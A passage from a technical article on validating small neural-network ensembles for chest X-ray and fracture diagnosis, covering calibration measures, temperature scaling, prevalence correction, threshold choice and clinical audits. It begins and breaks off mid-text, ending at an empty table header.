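The maps did not help warn of wrong results at the first two hospitals, and at the third they were a worse warning than confidence. Combining them with confidence did not help. Adding the maps to a detector fitted at the original hospital improved it by at most 0.011, even at the upper end of the confidence intervals, and in Hanoi it made the CNN's detector worse by 0.023. At the original hospital, results were wrong slightly more often when the map was more concentrated, but in Hanoi they were wrong less often.

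A false positive can have a convincing map because the network may be responding to something in the chest that resembles the disease. The study tested only one way of summarising a map, and no doctors took part, so a radiologist might notice a detail that enrichment misses. The CNN's confidence was a better guide than the map, but still a modest one. Keeping only the more confident half of its positive results in Hanoi reduced the share that were wrong from 57% to 42%.

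### One external test or repeated local ones

Testing at a second hospital adds one more sample of patients, with its own sampling error. Yu and colleagues note that external test sets are usually smaller than internal ones, so a small drop in performance, or no drop, may be due to chance.

The second test set may also be easier than the first. The average AUC of Chapagai and colleagues' CNN rose from 0.829 at the original hospital to 0.893 in Hanoi, although the network had not improved. Five radiologists had labelled each Hanoi image, whereas software had extracted the original hospital's labels from reports, and cleaner labels can raise a measured AUC. All the Hanoi images were also standard views taken from back to front, while almost two in five of the original test images were not. A higher external score therefore does not prove that a network works everywhere. It may also reflect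 a shortcut that works at both hospitals.

These limits are a reason to test the network repeatedly at the hospitals that use it. A local test includes the hospital's own scanners and patients, and repeating it can catch the effects of new equipment or a software update. Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues found that thresholds differed between versions of the same product, so a good result can become outdated when the supplier releases a new version.

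The main objection is the number of X-rays required, which depends heavily on how common the condition is. If 15% of X-rays show a fracture, as in the test by Jones and colleagues, a hospital would need about 920 X-rays to collect 138 fractures. At the tuberculosis rate in the mobile screening programme that Melendez and colleagues studied, a programme would have to screen about 62,000 people to find 138 cases. Few screening programmes could repeat that for every software update.

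A smaller local test can still catch a serious failure. If software with a promised sensitivity of 90% found only 32 of 50 confirmed tuberculosis cases, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would be 50% to 76%. That range is too wide for a precise estimate, but it excludes the promised 90%. A hospital can also notice some failures without any confirmed diagnoses, such as a network suddenly flagging almost everyone or no one.

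A large independent test is still worth doing first because it can compare products on the same patients and rule out poor ones before any hospital uses them, more reliably than a small local test can. The South African study did this well, and it also showed why a hospital should not copy the threshold from someone else's test. For a small X-ray ensemble, it is reasonable to test the frozen model at another hospital, then set the threshold on local patients if the model still ranks patients well there, and then check that threshold on a separate local group.

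## Whether the stated probabilities can be trusted

A threshold chosen on local patients determines which images a network flags. Many tools also display the network's score, for example as "90% likely", and a doctor may act on that number. A stated probability of 90% is reliable only if about 90 of every 100 patients who receive it have the disease. This agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration, and neither accuracy nor AUC measures it.

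### What a doctor loses

Suppose a network gives each of 100 patients a 90% probability of tuberculosis, but only 70 have it. A doctor who starts treatment without further tests at 85% or above would treat all 100, expecting about 10 to be healthy when 30 are. If the network had output 70%, the doctor would have ordered another test first.

If an ensemble gives a probability of 90% when the correct figure is 70%, the error carries over into later decisions. A probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. If a follow-up test comes back negative and divides the odds by ten, the doctor arrives at odds of 0.9 to 1, or 47%, and may still treat. Starting from 70%, the same result leaves a probability of 19%.

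Accuracy and AUC don't measure whether a network's stated probabilities are right. Moving all its scores proportionally closer to 0.5 would leave both measures unchanged, because the scores would keep their order and stay on the same side of 0.5. *Perioperative risk scores*, an article on predicting the outcome of surgery, describes how a model can separate patients well and still give a risk near 100% to a group in which 75% have the outcome. *Calibration*, a 2019 article on medical prediction models, reports that systematic reviews found far fewer assessments of calibration, the match between predicted and observed risk, than of discrimination, the ability to rank patients. None of the chest X-ray ensemble studies that Seelaboyina and Khan reviewed measured calibration.

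### Three measures on ten patients

Here are invented results for ten patients, grouped by the probability of disease that a network gave them:

| Stated probability | Patients | With the disease | Observed share | Gap | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 3 × 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.84 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 3 × 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.84 |

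A reliability diagram plots each group's stated probability on the horizontal axis and its observed share on the vertical axis. With perfect calibration, every point lies on the diagonal. Here the points are (0.1, 0.25), (0.6, 0.50) and (0.9, 0.75), so the low probabilities are too low and the high ones too high. This pattern is called overconfidence, and the opposite is called underconfidence.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of patients in each group:

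ECE = 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.14

Real scores rarely coincide, so researchers first sort them into bins, often 15 of equal width. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use a slightly different version of ECE. They sort images by confidence, the probability that the network gives to the label it chose, and compare that with accuracy. The two versions agree on the ten patients but not always. If a network outputs 10% for a group where nobody is ill and 90% for an equally large group where 80% are, its ECE is 0.10 in the first version. In the second it is zero, because the network's confidence is 90% in both groups and the two errors cancel.

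The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for disease and 0 for health:

Brier score = (0.84 + 0.52 + 0.84) / 10 = 0.22

A lower Brier score is better. Some studies add the squared errors for both labels, which doubles the score. If the network had output the observed shares of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, its Brier score would have been 0.20. Poor calibration therefore accounts for 0.02 of its actual score of 0.22, and the rest reflects how imperfectly the network separates sick patients from healthy ones.

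ECE and the Brier score can rank networks differently. Half of the ten patients have the disease, so a program that output 0.5 for everyone would have an ECE of zero but be useless for diagnosis. Its Brier score would be 0.25, worse than the network's. But *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to measures for medical image analysis, points out that the Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination, so a good score does not prove that the probabilities are right. A developer needs both measures, and preferably also the diagram with the number of patients in each bin.

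### Why ECE misleads on small test sets

A single patient can change whether a network appears well calibrated. If one more of the four patients given a probability of 0.9 had been healthy, their gap would have grown from 0.15 to 0.40 and the ECE from 0.14 to 0.24.

Small samples also raise ECE on average. ECE uses the absolute size of each gap, so chance deviations in different bins add up instead of cancelling. Suppose a network correctly gives a group of patients a 90% probability. With 10 patients in the group, the observed share will differ from 90% by an average of 7 percentage points. The average difference falls to 2.4 points with 100 patients and 0.8 with 1,000. The single-centre pneumonia study described earlier had 75 test images, or five per bin if they were spread evenly over 15 bins.

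Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, ran a million simulations of a perfectly calibrated network, each with 200 cases. The usual expected calibration error (ECE) was consistently large, although the true error was zero. This bias was most severe for perfectly calibrated networks, and using bins with equal numbers of cases reduced it. The usual ECE also picked the best of three recalibration methods for only three of ten networks, compared with seven for a version that adapts the number of bins to the data.

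Small test sets can inflate expected calibration error (ECE), which can make calibration appear to differ between two groups of patients when it doesn't. Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues (2023), in *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis*, trained CNNs to recognise malignant skin lesions on a collection with about 20 times as many light-skinned as dark-skinned patients. Calibration seemed to be worse for dark-skinned patients, but the difference disappeared when the researchers cut the light-skinned test group down to the same size. A smaller sample also makes real differences harder to detect, so they repeated the test on simulated data with known probabilities. ECE rose as the test set shrank, while the part of the Brier score due to poor calibration hardly changed.

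On an X-ray test set of a few hundred images, an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.05 could arise by chance even if the network's probabilities were accurate. A developer can check this by keeping the network's scores, drawing random outcomes as if each score were the true probability, and recomputing the ECE many times. The observed ECE is evidence of poor calibration only if it is well above the simulated values.

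### Temperature scaling

Networks tend to become overconfident during training. Once a network classifies almost every training image correctly, further training can still lower the loss by moving its scores closer to 0 and 1. Guo and colleagues found that this happens more in larger networks. Most of the networks they tested had an expected calibration error (ECE) between 4% and 10%.

Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides the number z that the network computes before the sigmoid function by a constant T, the temperature:

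corrected probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

Temperature scaling corrects a probability by dividing its log-odds, z, by a temperature, T. The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest loss on validation images, without changing the network. A T above 1 pulls every probability towards 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes them towards 0 or 1. For example, a score of 0.90 has a z of 2.20. With a T of 2.6, z/T is 0.85 and the corrected probability is 0.70. The same temperature turns 0.99 into 0.85 and 0.60 into 0.54.

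Temperature scaling suits small projects because it fits only one number. Guo and colleagues adapted an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 to classify 200 bird species using 5,994 photographs, and temperature scaling cut the network's expected calibration error (ECE) from 9.2% to 1.9%. A more flexible method, which fits tens of thousands of numbers, overfitted the validation images and raised the ECE to 21.1%.

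But temperature scaling adjusts only one number, so it cannot correct scores that are all too high or all too low. It never moves a score across 0.5, so it could not have corrected NASNetLarge, which gave every tuberculosis patient in the Montgomery set a score below 0.5. Platt scaling, an older method, multiplies z by one number and adds another, and the added number shifts all scores up or down. Seelaboyina and Khan used it to reduce the ECE of their averaged ensemble from 0.397 to 0.013. Both methods assume that future images resemble the validation images.

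### Why averaging good probabilities can make them too cautious

It seems natural to calibrate each member of an ensemble and then average them, but the average may be less well calibrated than the members. Take 100 patients with a disease and 100 without it. Two networks each give a probability of 80% or 20%, and each is right about 80% of the patients in both groups. Both are perfectly calibrated. If they rely on independent evidence, their outputs combine like this:

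| Outputs | Diseased | Healthy | Average of the two | True share with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 80% | 64 | 4 | 80% | 94% |
| 80% and 20% | 32 | 32 | 50% | 50% |
| 20% and 20% | 4 | 64 | 20% | 6% |

In the first row, the odds of disease before the X-ray are even. Each network's 80% result multiplies those odds by 4, so two independent results give odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%. Averaging the results gives 80%, which would be correct if the networks were identical, because the second result would add no evidence. Networks in a real ensemble use the same image and share much of their evidence, so the correct probability usually lies between the two.

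In this example, averaging raises the ECE from zero to about 0.10 but improves the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.13, because the average separates the patients better. A temperature of 0.5 doubles z, which changes the average's 80% to 94% and its 20% to 6%. The ECE then returns to zero and the Brier score falls to 0.12.

In *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, Wu and Gales (2021) proved that an ensemble's confidence in its chosen label cannot exceed the average of its members' confidence in their own choices. If the members are calibrated, their average confidence equals their average accuracy. An ensemble that is more accurate than its average member, which is the reason for building one, must therefore be underconfident overall. The effect was small in their tests on everyday photographs. Calibrating the members before combining them left an expected calibration error (ECE) of 1.6% to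 3.2%, depending on the network design, while calibrating afterwards left 1.6% to 2.2%.

Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, found a larger effect with scarce data. They trained ensembles of 30 networks on a few hundred to a few thousand images:

| Images (training and validation) | ECE, single network | ECE, plain average | ECE, average then calibrated |
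|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 7.3% | 13.9% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 5,000 | 5.4% | 17.8% | 2.1% |
| Imagenette, 1,000 | 14.5% | 18.2% | 3.5% |
| Retinal photographs, 5,000 | 3.0% | 4.9% | 2.9% |

The first three rows use everyday photographs, and the last uses retinal photographs, the only medical images, to test for diabetic eye disease. In every row, averaging raised accuracy, by two to nine percentage points, but made calibration worse. On the retinal photographs, calibration worsened only modestly, and calibrating the averaged predictions brought the ECE back to that of a single network.

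All these networks were trained with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels and tends to make networks underconfident. Averaging then lowered their confidence further. Because averaging lowers confidence, it improves calibration only if confidence was too high. When overconfident networks were trained without mixup on the full 50,000 CIFAR-100 images, averaging reduced the ECE from 9.8% to 5.9%. After Rahaman and Thiery had calibrated the same networks individually, to an ECE of 2.1%, averaging raised it to 13.2%.

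They also showed how much confidence an average loses. Their measure is the Brier score minus the value it would have if the stated probabilities were correct. It is zero for a calibrated network and negative for an underconfident one. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, averaging M members with equal weights lowers their mean value by

(1 − 1/M) × D

where D is the average squared difference between two members' probabilities. Members that disagree more lose more confidence, and so do larger ensembles. For the same D, three members lose about two thirds of D and 30 members lose almost all of it.

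Rahaman and Thiery therefore recommend averaging first and then fitting one temperature to the average. This needs few validation images, but with only 50, the ECE on CIFAR-10 varied with a standard deviation of 2.9 points, depending on which 50 they used.

### Why ensembles do better on unfamiliar images

A much larger study seems to contradict these results. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks, including chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. They tested each model on data from its training source and on data from another source. For the chest X-rays, they trained on images from Stanford and tested on 25,000 from Boston. They then averaged the predictions of random groups of three models.

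Ensembling improved calibration on both familiar and shifted data. On shifted data, the best method was to calibrate the members first and then average their predictions, an order that Rahaman and Thiery advise against. On familiar data, averaging first and then calibrating often gave a lower expected calibration error (ECE), including on the chest X-rays.

The results fit together if networks become overconfident on unfamiliar images. Suppose three calibrated members, once averaged, give a group of patients a probability of 75%. At the original hospital 82% of the group have the disease, because the ensemble is better than its members. At a new hospital the network recognises the disease less well, and only 74% do. These invented figures show what each order of work would achieve:

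| Method | Stated probability | Gap at the original hospital | Gap at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrate members, then average | 75% | 7 points too low | 1 point too high |
| Average, then calibrate | 82% | None | 8 points too high |

Averaging the networks' probabilities makes the ensemble less confident, which helps offset overconfidence at a new hospital, where it makes more errors. Calibrating the averaged probabilities on data from the original hospital raises the confidence again and removes this protection.

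The two studies also differ in how much averaging could lower confidence. Averaging three networks lowers it less than averaging 30, and networks trained on 130,000 chest X-rays probably disagree less than networks trained on 1,000 photographs, which would also limit the drop. That may be why Roschewitz and colleagues found ensembles better calibrated even on familiar data, where averaging calibrated networks should in theory make calibration somewhat worse. Part of the improvement in their Brier scores also comes from better classification.

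Small X-ray projects have a similar amount of data to the earlier study, but their models are then used on data from other hospitals, as in the later one. Roschewitz and colleagues had 23,086 chest X-rays for calibration, so the advantage they found in calibrating each member may shrink when there are only 75. If a hospital has labelled X-rays of its own patients, the safest method is to average the members' predictions and calibrate the average on those X-rays. Without local labels, calibrating each member before averaging is the better choice.

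Roschewitz and colleagues obtained the best calibration overall by averaging models adapted from foundation models. They compared these with networks trained from random initial weights, so the advantage over ImageNet-pretrained CNNs could be smaller.

### A temperature fitted at another hospital

Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, tested whether temperature scaling carries over from one hospital system to another. They trained a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 on 191,027 chest X-rays from Stanford to detect collapsed lungs and fluid around the lungs. They fitted one temperature per network and finding on other Stanford images, then applied it unchanged to about 1,800 images from Boston. The last two columns give the average confidence of the wrong answers:

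| Network and finding | ECE before | ECE after | Wrong answers before | Wrong answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, collapsed lung | 0.022 | 0.028 | 83% | 86% |
| ResNet-50, fluid | 0.181 | 0.181 | 72% | 76% |
| DenseNet-121, collapsed lung | 0.049 | 0.046 | 79% | 82% |
| DenseNet-121, fluid | 0.100 | 0.105 | 70% | 74% |

ECE barely changed, and confidence in wrong answers rose in all four settings. It rose because the temperatures were all between 0.75 and 0.82, and any T below 1 makes every answer more confident, right or wrong. A T above 1 would have made a network less confident in its errors, so the study doesn't show that temperature scaling is harmful in general. But the correction chosen at Stanford was of no use in Boston, and it made no improvement for fluid around the lungs, where the ECE was largest.

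Zhang, Lam and colleagues estimated the temperatures from a calibration set of only 202 images, which they had already used to choose the best version of each network. At the 3.5% rate they give for collapsed lungs in the Stanford data, the set would have contained about seven cases. A larger set might have produced different temperatures.

ResNet-50's ECE for collapsed lungs was 0.080 at Stanford and 0.022 in Boston, which the paper attributes to the condition being more common in Boston. But the Stanford figure comes from the same 202 images, few enough to inflate an ECE noticeably, so the small sample may account for some of the difference.

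These were single networks, so the results don't contradict those of Roschewitz and colleagues, who used images from the same two sources. Averaging several networks might have offset some of the added confidence.

### Correcting for a different prevalence

Even a perfectly calibrated network gives wrong probabilities where the disease is rarer than in its training data. About half of the Shenzhen images show tuberculosis. If a network trained on such a mix gives a patient a 95% probability of tuberculosis, the odds are 19 to 1. Since the two groups were equally common in training, that score must be 19 times as frequent among people with the disease as among healthy people. In a clinic where 10% of patients have tuberculosis, healthy people outnumber them nine to one, so the same score means odds of 19 to 9, or a probability of 68%.

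The general rule is

new odds = old odds × (odds of disease in the new place) / (odds of disease in the training data)

It gives these results for a network calibrated at a prevalence of 50%:

| Stated at 50% prevalence | Corrected for 10% | Corrected for 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 68% | 16% |
| 80% | 31% | 4% |
| 50% | 10% | 1% |

The correction needs no new images or retraining. *ARMD-Predict* (2026) describes a web tool that predicts antibiotic resistance and adjusts each probability this way when a hospital outside the study enters its own resistance rate. Because every patient's odds change by the same factor, the ranking of patients and the AUC stay the same. The threshold for flagging patients has to change with the probabilities, or the clinic will flag fewer patients than it intended.

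The rule assumes that the two places differ only in the proportion of people with the disease, so diseased patients look the same in both, as do healthy ones. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), which applies the correction to image classifiers, states that this assumption ignores differences in how hospitals take images and how the disease appears. The paper calls validation on data from the new site indispensable.

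The assumption can easily fail for X-ray networks. A screening programme finds milder cases than a hospital ward, so a smaller share of its patients with the disease get high scores. Scars from old tuberculosis make high scores more common among people who are healthy now, as they did for qXR in South Africa. A new scanner can shift scores for people with and without the disease. In each case the factor of 19 is wrong, and adjusting the prevalence cannot correct it.

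The correction also carries over any earlier calibration error. If only 80% of the patients given a 95% probability at the training hospital had the disease, the correct probability at 10% prevalence is 31%, but the correction gives 68%.

A clinic may know its prevalence only roughly. A stated probability of 95% becomes 50% if the prevalence is 5%, and 77% if it is 15%. Showing the doctor that range would be more honest than showing a single figure.

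### Disagreement as a reason to ask a doctor

Disagreement among an ensemble's members is a further warning that a single network cannot give. If five members give a patient probabilities of 0.45, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.55, all five rate the image as ambiguous. If they give 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the average is also 0.5, but the members have learned different things about such images. A hospital could send the patients with the widest spread to a radiologist and use the ensemble for the rest.

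How well this works depends on whether the members make different errors. Suppose two networks are each right about 80% of patients, and the hospital refers everyone on whom they disagree. As with the ankle ensemble, assume that they are right or wrong together on some share of the images and err independently on the rest:

| Images on which they are right or wrong together | Patients referred | Errors among the rest |
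|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 6% |
| Half | 16% | 14% |
| 79%, the estimate for the ankle ensemble | 7% | 18% |
| All | 0% | 20% |

Given the estimated overlap in the ankle networks' errors, referral would barely reduce the error rate, though it would remove most of the mistakes if the errors were independent.

The evidence from real ensembles is no more encouraging. In the wrist study by Raisuddin and colleagues, the spread of the ensemble's predictions was a poor guide to which cases were difficult for doctors (AUC 0.62), though these were not necessarily the cases the ensemble got wrong.

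Rahaman and Thiery tested a related signal, the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is highest when the probability is spread evenly over all the labels. They trained networks on the ten categories of CIFAR-10 and then showed them pictures from other categories, which ought to produce more uncertainty. The gap between the median entropy of unfamiliar and familiar pictures was 0.342 for single networks and 0.359 for an ensemble, so averaging added little. Calibrating the ensemble with temperature scaling widened the gap to 0.521. But a referral rule depends on how patients rank by entropy, and in a yes-or-no diagnosis temperature scaling doesn't change that ranking, so the wider gap would not help a hospital choose whom to refer.

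Neither study measured how many errors remain after a hospital refers, say, the tenth of patients whose diagnoses are most uncertain, though this is what a hospital would most need to know. Until someone measures this for a given X-ray ensemble, a hospital can reasonably take a second look when the networks disagree, but their agreement doesn't justify skipping one.

This method cannot detect errors that all the members share (b in the formula given earlier), because the spread between members reflects only the part of their variation that is not shared.

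A shortcut can produce such errors with high confidence. Zhang, Lam and colleagues examined their DenseNet-121 in Boston and found eight images without a collapsed lung for which it gave a probability of at least 90% that one was present. In all eight, the heatmap highlighted the upper right lung, as it did in 15 of 18 confident and correct results. They suggest that the network had learned where collapsed lungs tend to occur in the Stanford data, perhaps because inserting a catheter on the right side had caused many of them. The numbers are small and heatmaps are weak evidence, but several networks trained on the same Stanford images could easily learn the same pattern and produce the same false alarms.

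ResNet-50, trained on the same images, made four such confident false alarms, and its heatmaps were more spread out. Disagreement between members of different designs may therefore reveal some of their shortcuts, though Zhang, Lam and colleagues do not report whether the four images were among the eight. A hospital can find the errors that every member makes only if doctors read a random sample of the X-rays on which all members agree.

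## From test results to use with patients

Even if a network does well at a new hospital and gives reliable probabilities, most of the patients it flags may not have the disease, because the disease is usually much rarer among a clinic's patients than in the test set.

### How many positive results are right

Suppose a tuberculosis tool has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%. In a test set where half the people have tuberculosis, 90% of its positive results are correct. A screening programme then uses it on 10,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease. The tool detects 90 of them and wrongly flags 990 of the 9,900 people without it, so only about 8% of its 1,080 positive results are correct.

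| Prevalence | Cases found in 10,000 people | Cases missed | False alarms | Positive results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 500 | 90% |
| 15% | 1,350 | 150 | 850 | 61% |
| 5% | 450 | 50 | 950 | 32% |
| 1% | 90 | 10 | 990 | 8% |

Accuracy is 90% in every row, so it gives no hint of the change.

The prevalences in the lower rows are realistic. The World Health Organization's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* puts the typical prevalence of tuberculosis below 5% in screening, which looks for disease in people who have not sought care, and at 10% to 20% in triage, which sorts people who come to a clinic with symptoms or risk factors. On the Montgomery images, 79% of VGG19's positive results were correct, but at a prevalence of 1% only 5% would be, even with the same sensitivity and specificity.

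A tool can still be worth using when only 8% of its positive results are correct. The programme needs 1,080 sputum tests instead of 10,000 and finds 90 of the 100 cases. Among the people it clears, about one in 890 has tuberculosis, compared with one in 100 before the X-ray. Treating a positive result as a diagnosis does harm because most positive results are wrong. People who screen positive should have a confirmatory test before starting treatment, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025).

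A cheap extra test between the X-ray and the sputum test can reduce the false alarms only if it adds information that the X-ray lacks. C-reactive protein (CRP), a blood marker of inflammation, apparently adds too little. IDSA Reporter's *Adding CRP to CAD-guided TB screening offers no benefit* (2026) reports that software-guided screening did no better when CRP was added.

When a disease is rare, the share of positive results that are correct depends more on specificity than on sensitivity. In the 1% row, raising sensitivity to 100% would increase that share only from 8% to 9%, while raising specificity to 99% would increase it to 48%.

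Two fracture systems show the same effect. When Jones and colleagues tested their ten-network ensemble, 15% of the images showed a fracture. The ensemble's specificity was only 81.3%, so just 47.4% of its positive results were right. Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022), in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, tested a single network for hip fractures, trained on 45,786 images. At a similar prevalence of 14%, its sensitivity was 94.5% and its specificity 99.1%, so about 94% of its positive results would be right. This comparison doesn't show that ensembles are less reliable than single networks, because Jones and colleagues had set their thresholds for high sensitivity. They suggest that a lower sensitivity with fewer false alarms might help doctors more.

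### Easy patients and difficult ones

The calculation for 10,000 people assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the prevalence changes. They often change, because screening finds earlier disease than triage does. WHO notes that software may then need a different threshold to perform as well, or may not perform as well at any threshold. Old scars and other infections also make people without tuberculosis harder to classify.

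Jones and colleagues' results give an idea of how much difficult images matter. The three specialists who read each test image disagreed about 1,265 of the 16,019. The published rates for all images and for the unanimous ones are enough to calculate roughly how the ensemble did on the rest:

| Test X-rays | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| All 16,019 | 95.2% | 81.3% |
| 14,754 on which the specialists agreed | 98.2% | 83.5% |
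| 1,265 on which they disagreed | about 84% | about 44% |

Some of the answers counted as errors in the last row may be correct, because the reference standard there is only a two-to-one vote. Even so, a developer who dropped the disputed images to get cleaner labels would report a sensitivity of 98%, while a doctor who used the tool only for doubtful cases would get a much lower sensitivity.

The comparison group can matter even more. Google's 2021 study, *Deep learning for distinguishing normal versus abnormal chest radiographs*, trained a network on 250,066 X-rays from India to separate normal from abnormal images, then tested it on diseases it had not been trained to recognise. Its AUC was 0.95 and 0.97 on the Shenzhen and Montgomery tuberculosis images, but only 0.68 and 0.65 on patients whom two Chicago hospitals had tested for COVID-19. A quarter of the patients without COVID-19 at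 one hospital, and almost a third at the other, had another abnormality on their X-ray, and many people with COVID-19 have a normal X-ray. A detector of abnormalities could not be expected to work well as a COVID-19 test, but a tuberculosis tool faces a similar problem in a clinic where most of the other patients have pneumonia or damaged lungs.

Test sets also leave out some patients. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues excluded hips with metal implants, because a fracture around an implant looks different and is a different kind of injury. This removed 18,981 of 69,344 hip images, or 27%. Their system can recognise implants and set those images aside, which is much safer than scoring them. A hospital still needs someone to read those images without the system's help.

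### Choosing a threshold

A threshold determines how many false alarms a clinic accepts for each extra case it finds. Let M be the harm of missing a patient with the disease and F the harm of a false alarm. If a patient has a probability p of disease, clearing that patient does an average harm of pM, and flagging does an average harm of (1 − p)F. Flagging is the better choice when

p > F / (F + M)

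If a missed case is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 1/20, or 0.05. Qin and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5, which is appropriate only if the two errors are equally bad. Few doctors would accept that assumption for an infectious and treatable disease.

This formula works only if the probabilities are calibrated. Otherwise the clinic can compare thresholds directly on labelled local patients. Suppose that lowering a threshold raises sensitivity from 90% to 95% and reduces specificity from 90% to 80%. The price of each extra case depends heavily on prevalence:

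| Use on 10,000 people | Extra cases found | Extra false alarms | False alarms per extra case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening, 1% prevalence | 5 | 990 | 198 |
| Triage, 15% prevalence | 75 | 850 | 11 |

A health service might pay for 11 sputum tests to find one more case but not for 198. It would then use two different thresholds for the same tool, even though it valued every missed case equally.

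Many studies choose the threshold that gives the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, as Zhang and colleagues did for wrist fractures. This rule implicitly treats one missed case as being as bad as (1 − prevalence) / prevalence false alarms, which is one if half the patients are ill and 99 if 1% are.

The shift in scores between sites also affects the choice. In the Google study, *Deep learning for distinguishing normal versus abnormal chest radiographs*, the researchers used 200 images to choose a threshold for each disease, aiming for a sensitivity of 95%. They then applied it to the remaining images from the same source and to a second source:

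| Test images | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis, Shenzhen (source of the 200 images) | 90% | 80% |
| Tuberculosis, Montgomery | 98% | 63% |
| COVID-19, first Chicago hospital (source of the 200 images) | 97% | 8% |
| COVID-19, second Chicago hospital | 91% | 10% |

The paper concludes that the thresholds carried over well to the second source. For tuberculosis, the sensitivity did, but the share of people without the disease who were flagged rose from 20% to 37%, which supports setting the threshold separately at each site. At the COVID-19 threshold, the network flagged 94% of patients at the first hospital, so it would have been little help in deciding whom to isolate.

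Most hospitals could collect 200 labelled images, but a threshold set on so few is imprecise. About 95 of the 200 Shenzhen images showed tuberculosis, so a sensitivity of 95% measured on them has a margin of error of about four percentage points. This may explain much of the drop to 90% on the other Shenzhen images.

The hip fracture network needed a far larger adjustment. On 81 images from Stanford, its AUC was still 0.980, but it missed 10 of 40 fractures at its original threshold of 0.62. To find 39 of the 40, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had to lower the threshold to 0.0001, which reduced specificity from 100% to 88%. They concluded that the network would have been clinically unusable at Stanford with its original threshold. They chose the new threshold using the same 81 images, so it would need checking on others.

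In practice, capacity often decides. Min (2026), in *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*, describes how a Médecins Sans Frontières project in Manila set the threshold for CAD4TB, one of the commercial products tested in South Africa. Staff sent everyone who scored above it for a sputum test. They started at 25 out of 100, which matched the 35% of people whom the project's radiologists had been referring. Two weeks later the software was referring 37.5%, and they raised the threshold to 28. After eight more months they raised it to 32:

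| Threshold | People referred | People found to have tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|
| 28, after eight months | 32.6% | 4.9% |
| 32 | Below 25% | 4.2% |

For every 1,000 people screened, the last threshold change avoided more than 76 sputum tests, and the project found seven fewer cases. Some of the difference could be due to chance or a change in who came for screening. The project cannot tell how many cases it missed at either threshold, because people who scored below it had no sputum test. Its method keeps the workload manageable, which is a legitimate aim, but a low referral rate does not show that sensitivity is good.

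### An audit of a hip fracture network

A tool with good average accuracy can still fail for a particular group of patients. The hip fracture network was a strong candidate for clinical use. On 200 fractured and 200 unfractured hips from Adelaide, it missed nine fractures and raised one false alarm, an error rate of 2.5%. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues then audited it. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) describes the method, which looks for the worst mistakes a system could make instead of its best performance.

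The auditors first wrote down what the network was for, how it could fail and what harm each failure could do. They then compared its results by age, sex and fracture type, using types a radiologist had defined in advance, and found nothing alarming. The network's AUC was 0.988 in people over 80. For subtle fractures it was 0.964, compared with 0.982 for the radiologists, but there were only nine subtle fractures.

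A radiologist then checked every error for patterns the prepared groups might not have shown. Several errors involved bones that were already abnormal, for example from Paget's disease, which disrupts the bone's internal structure. The team rechecked all 400 images and found six such hips, three of which the network had misclassified.

Six cases is a tiny sample, and with three errors the 95% interval for the error rate runs from about 19% to 81%. The auditors also chose to examine this group because they had noticed errors there, which tends to exaggerate the problem. But even the bottom of the interval is well above 2.5%, and the auditors say they aimed to find possible dangers, not to prove a difference. A simple way for a hospital to act on such a suspicion is to have a doctor check every patient with a known bone disease.

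No one could have found the problem from the overall accuracy, because without the six hips the error rate would only have fallen from 2.5% to 1.8%. The audit also found that the network had missed a badly displaced fracture, which a doctor would be unlikely to do. Doctors who know that a tool mostly makes the kinds of mistakes people make might not think to check for an error like that.

A small project team could do most of this audit in a few days, because the work requires only a radiologist and the existing list of errors. But a test set of 80 cases may not include anyone with a rare bone disease, in which case the audit will find no errors involving such a disease.

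### Doctors with and without the tool

Studies often compare a network with doctors, but a hospital usually wants to know how well doctors do with the network's help, and the two results can differ a lot. The comparison with doctors also depends on the test conditions and scoring. In the hip study, the network's AUC was 0.994 and the five radiologists' was 0.969. The radiologists had no information about the patient, and the analysis counted "likely fracture, needs further imaging" as no fracture. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues counted such answers as a fracture, the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985, with an interval from 0.958 to 1.000. They fairly point out that radiologists don't normally report this way, but the change in scoring removes most of the network's lead.

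*A Human-Algorithm Integration System for Hip Fracture Detection on Plain Radiography* tested the combination. Its algorithm learned from 3,605 pelvic X-rays, few enough for one hospital to collect, and 34 physicians read a separate test set with and without it. Their median sensitivity rose from 95% to 99% and their median specificity from 90% to 95%. At the 14% prevalence in Adelaide, those medians would mean the following for 1,000 hips:

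| | Fractures missed | False alarms |
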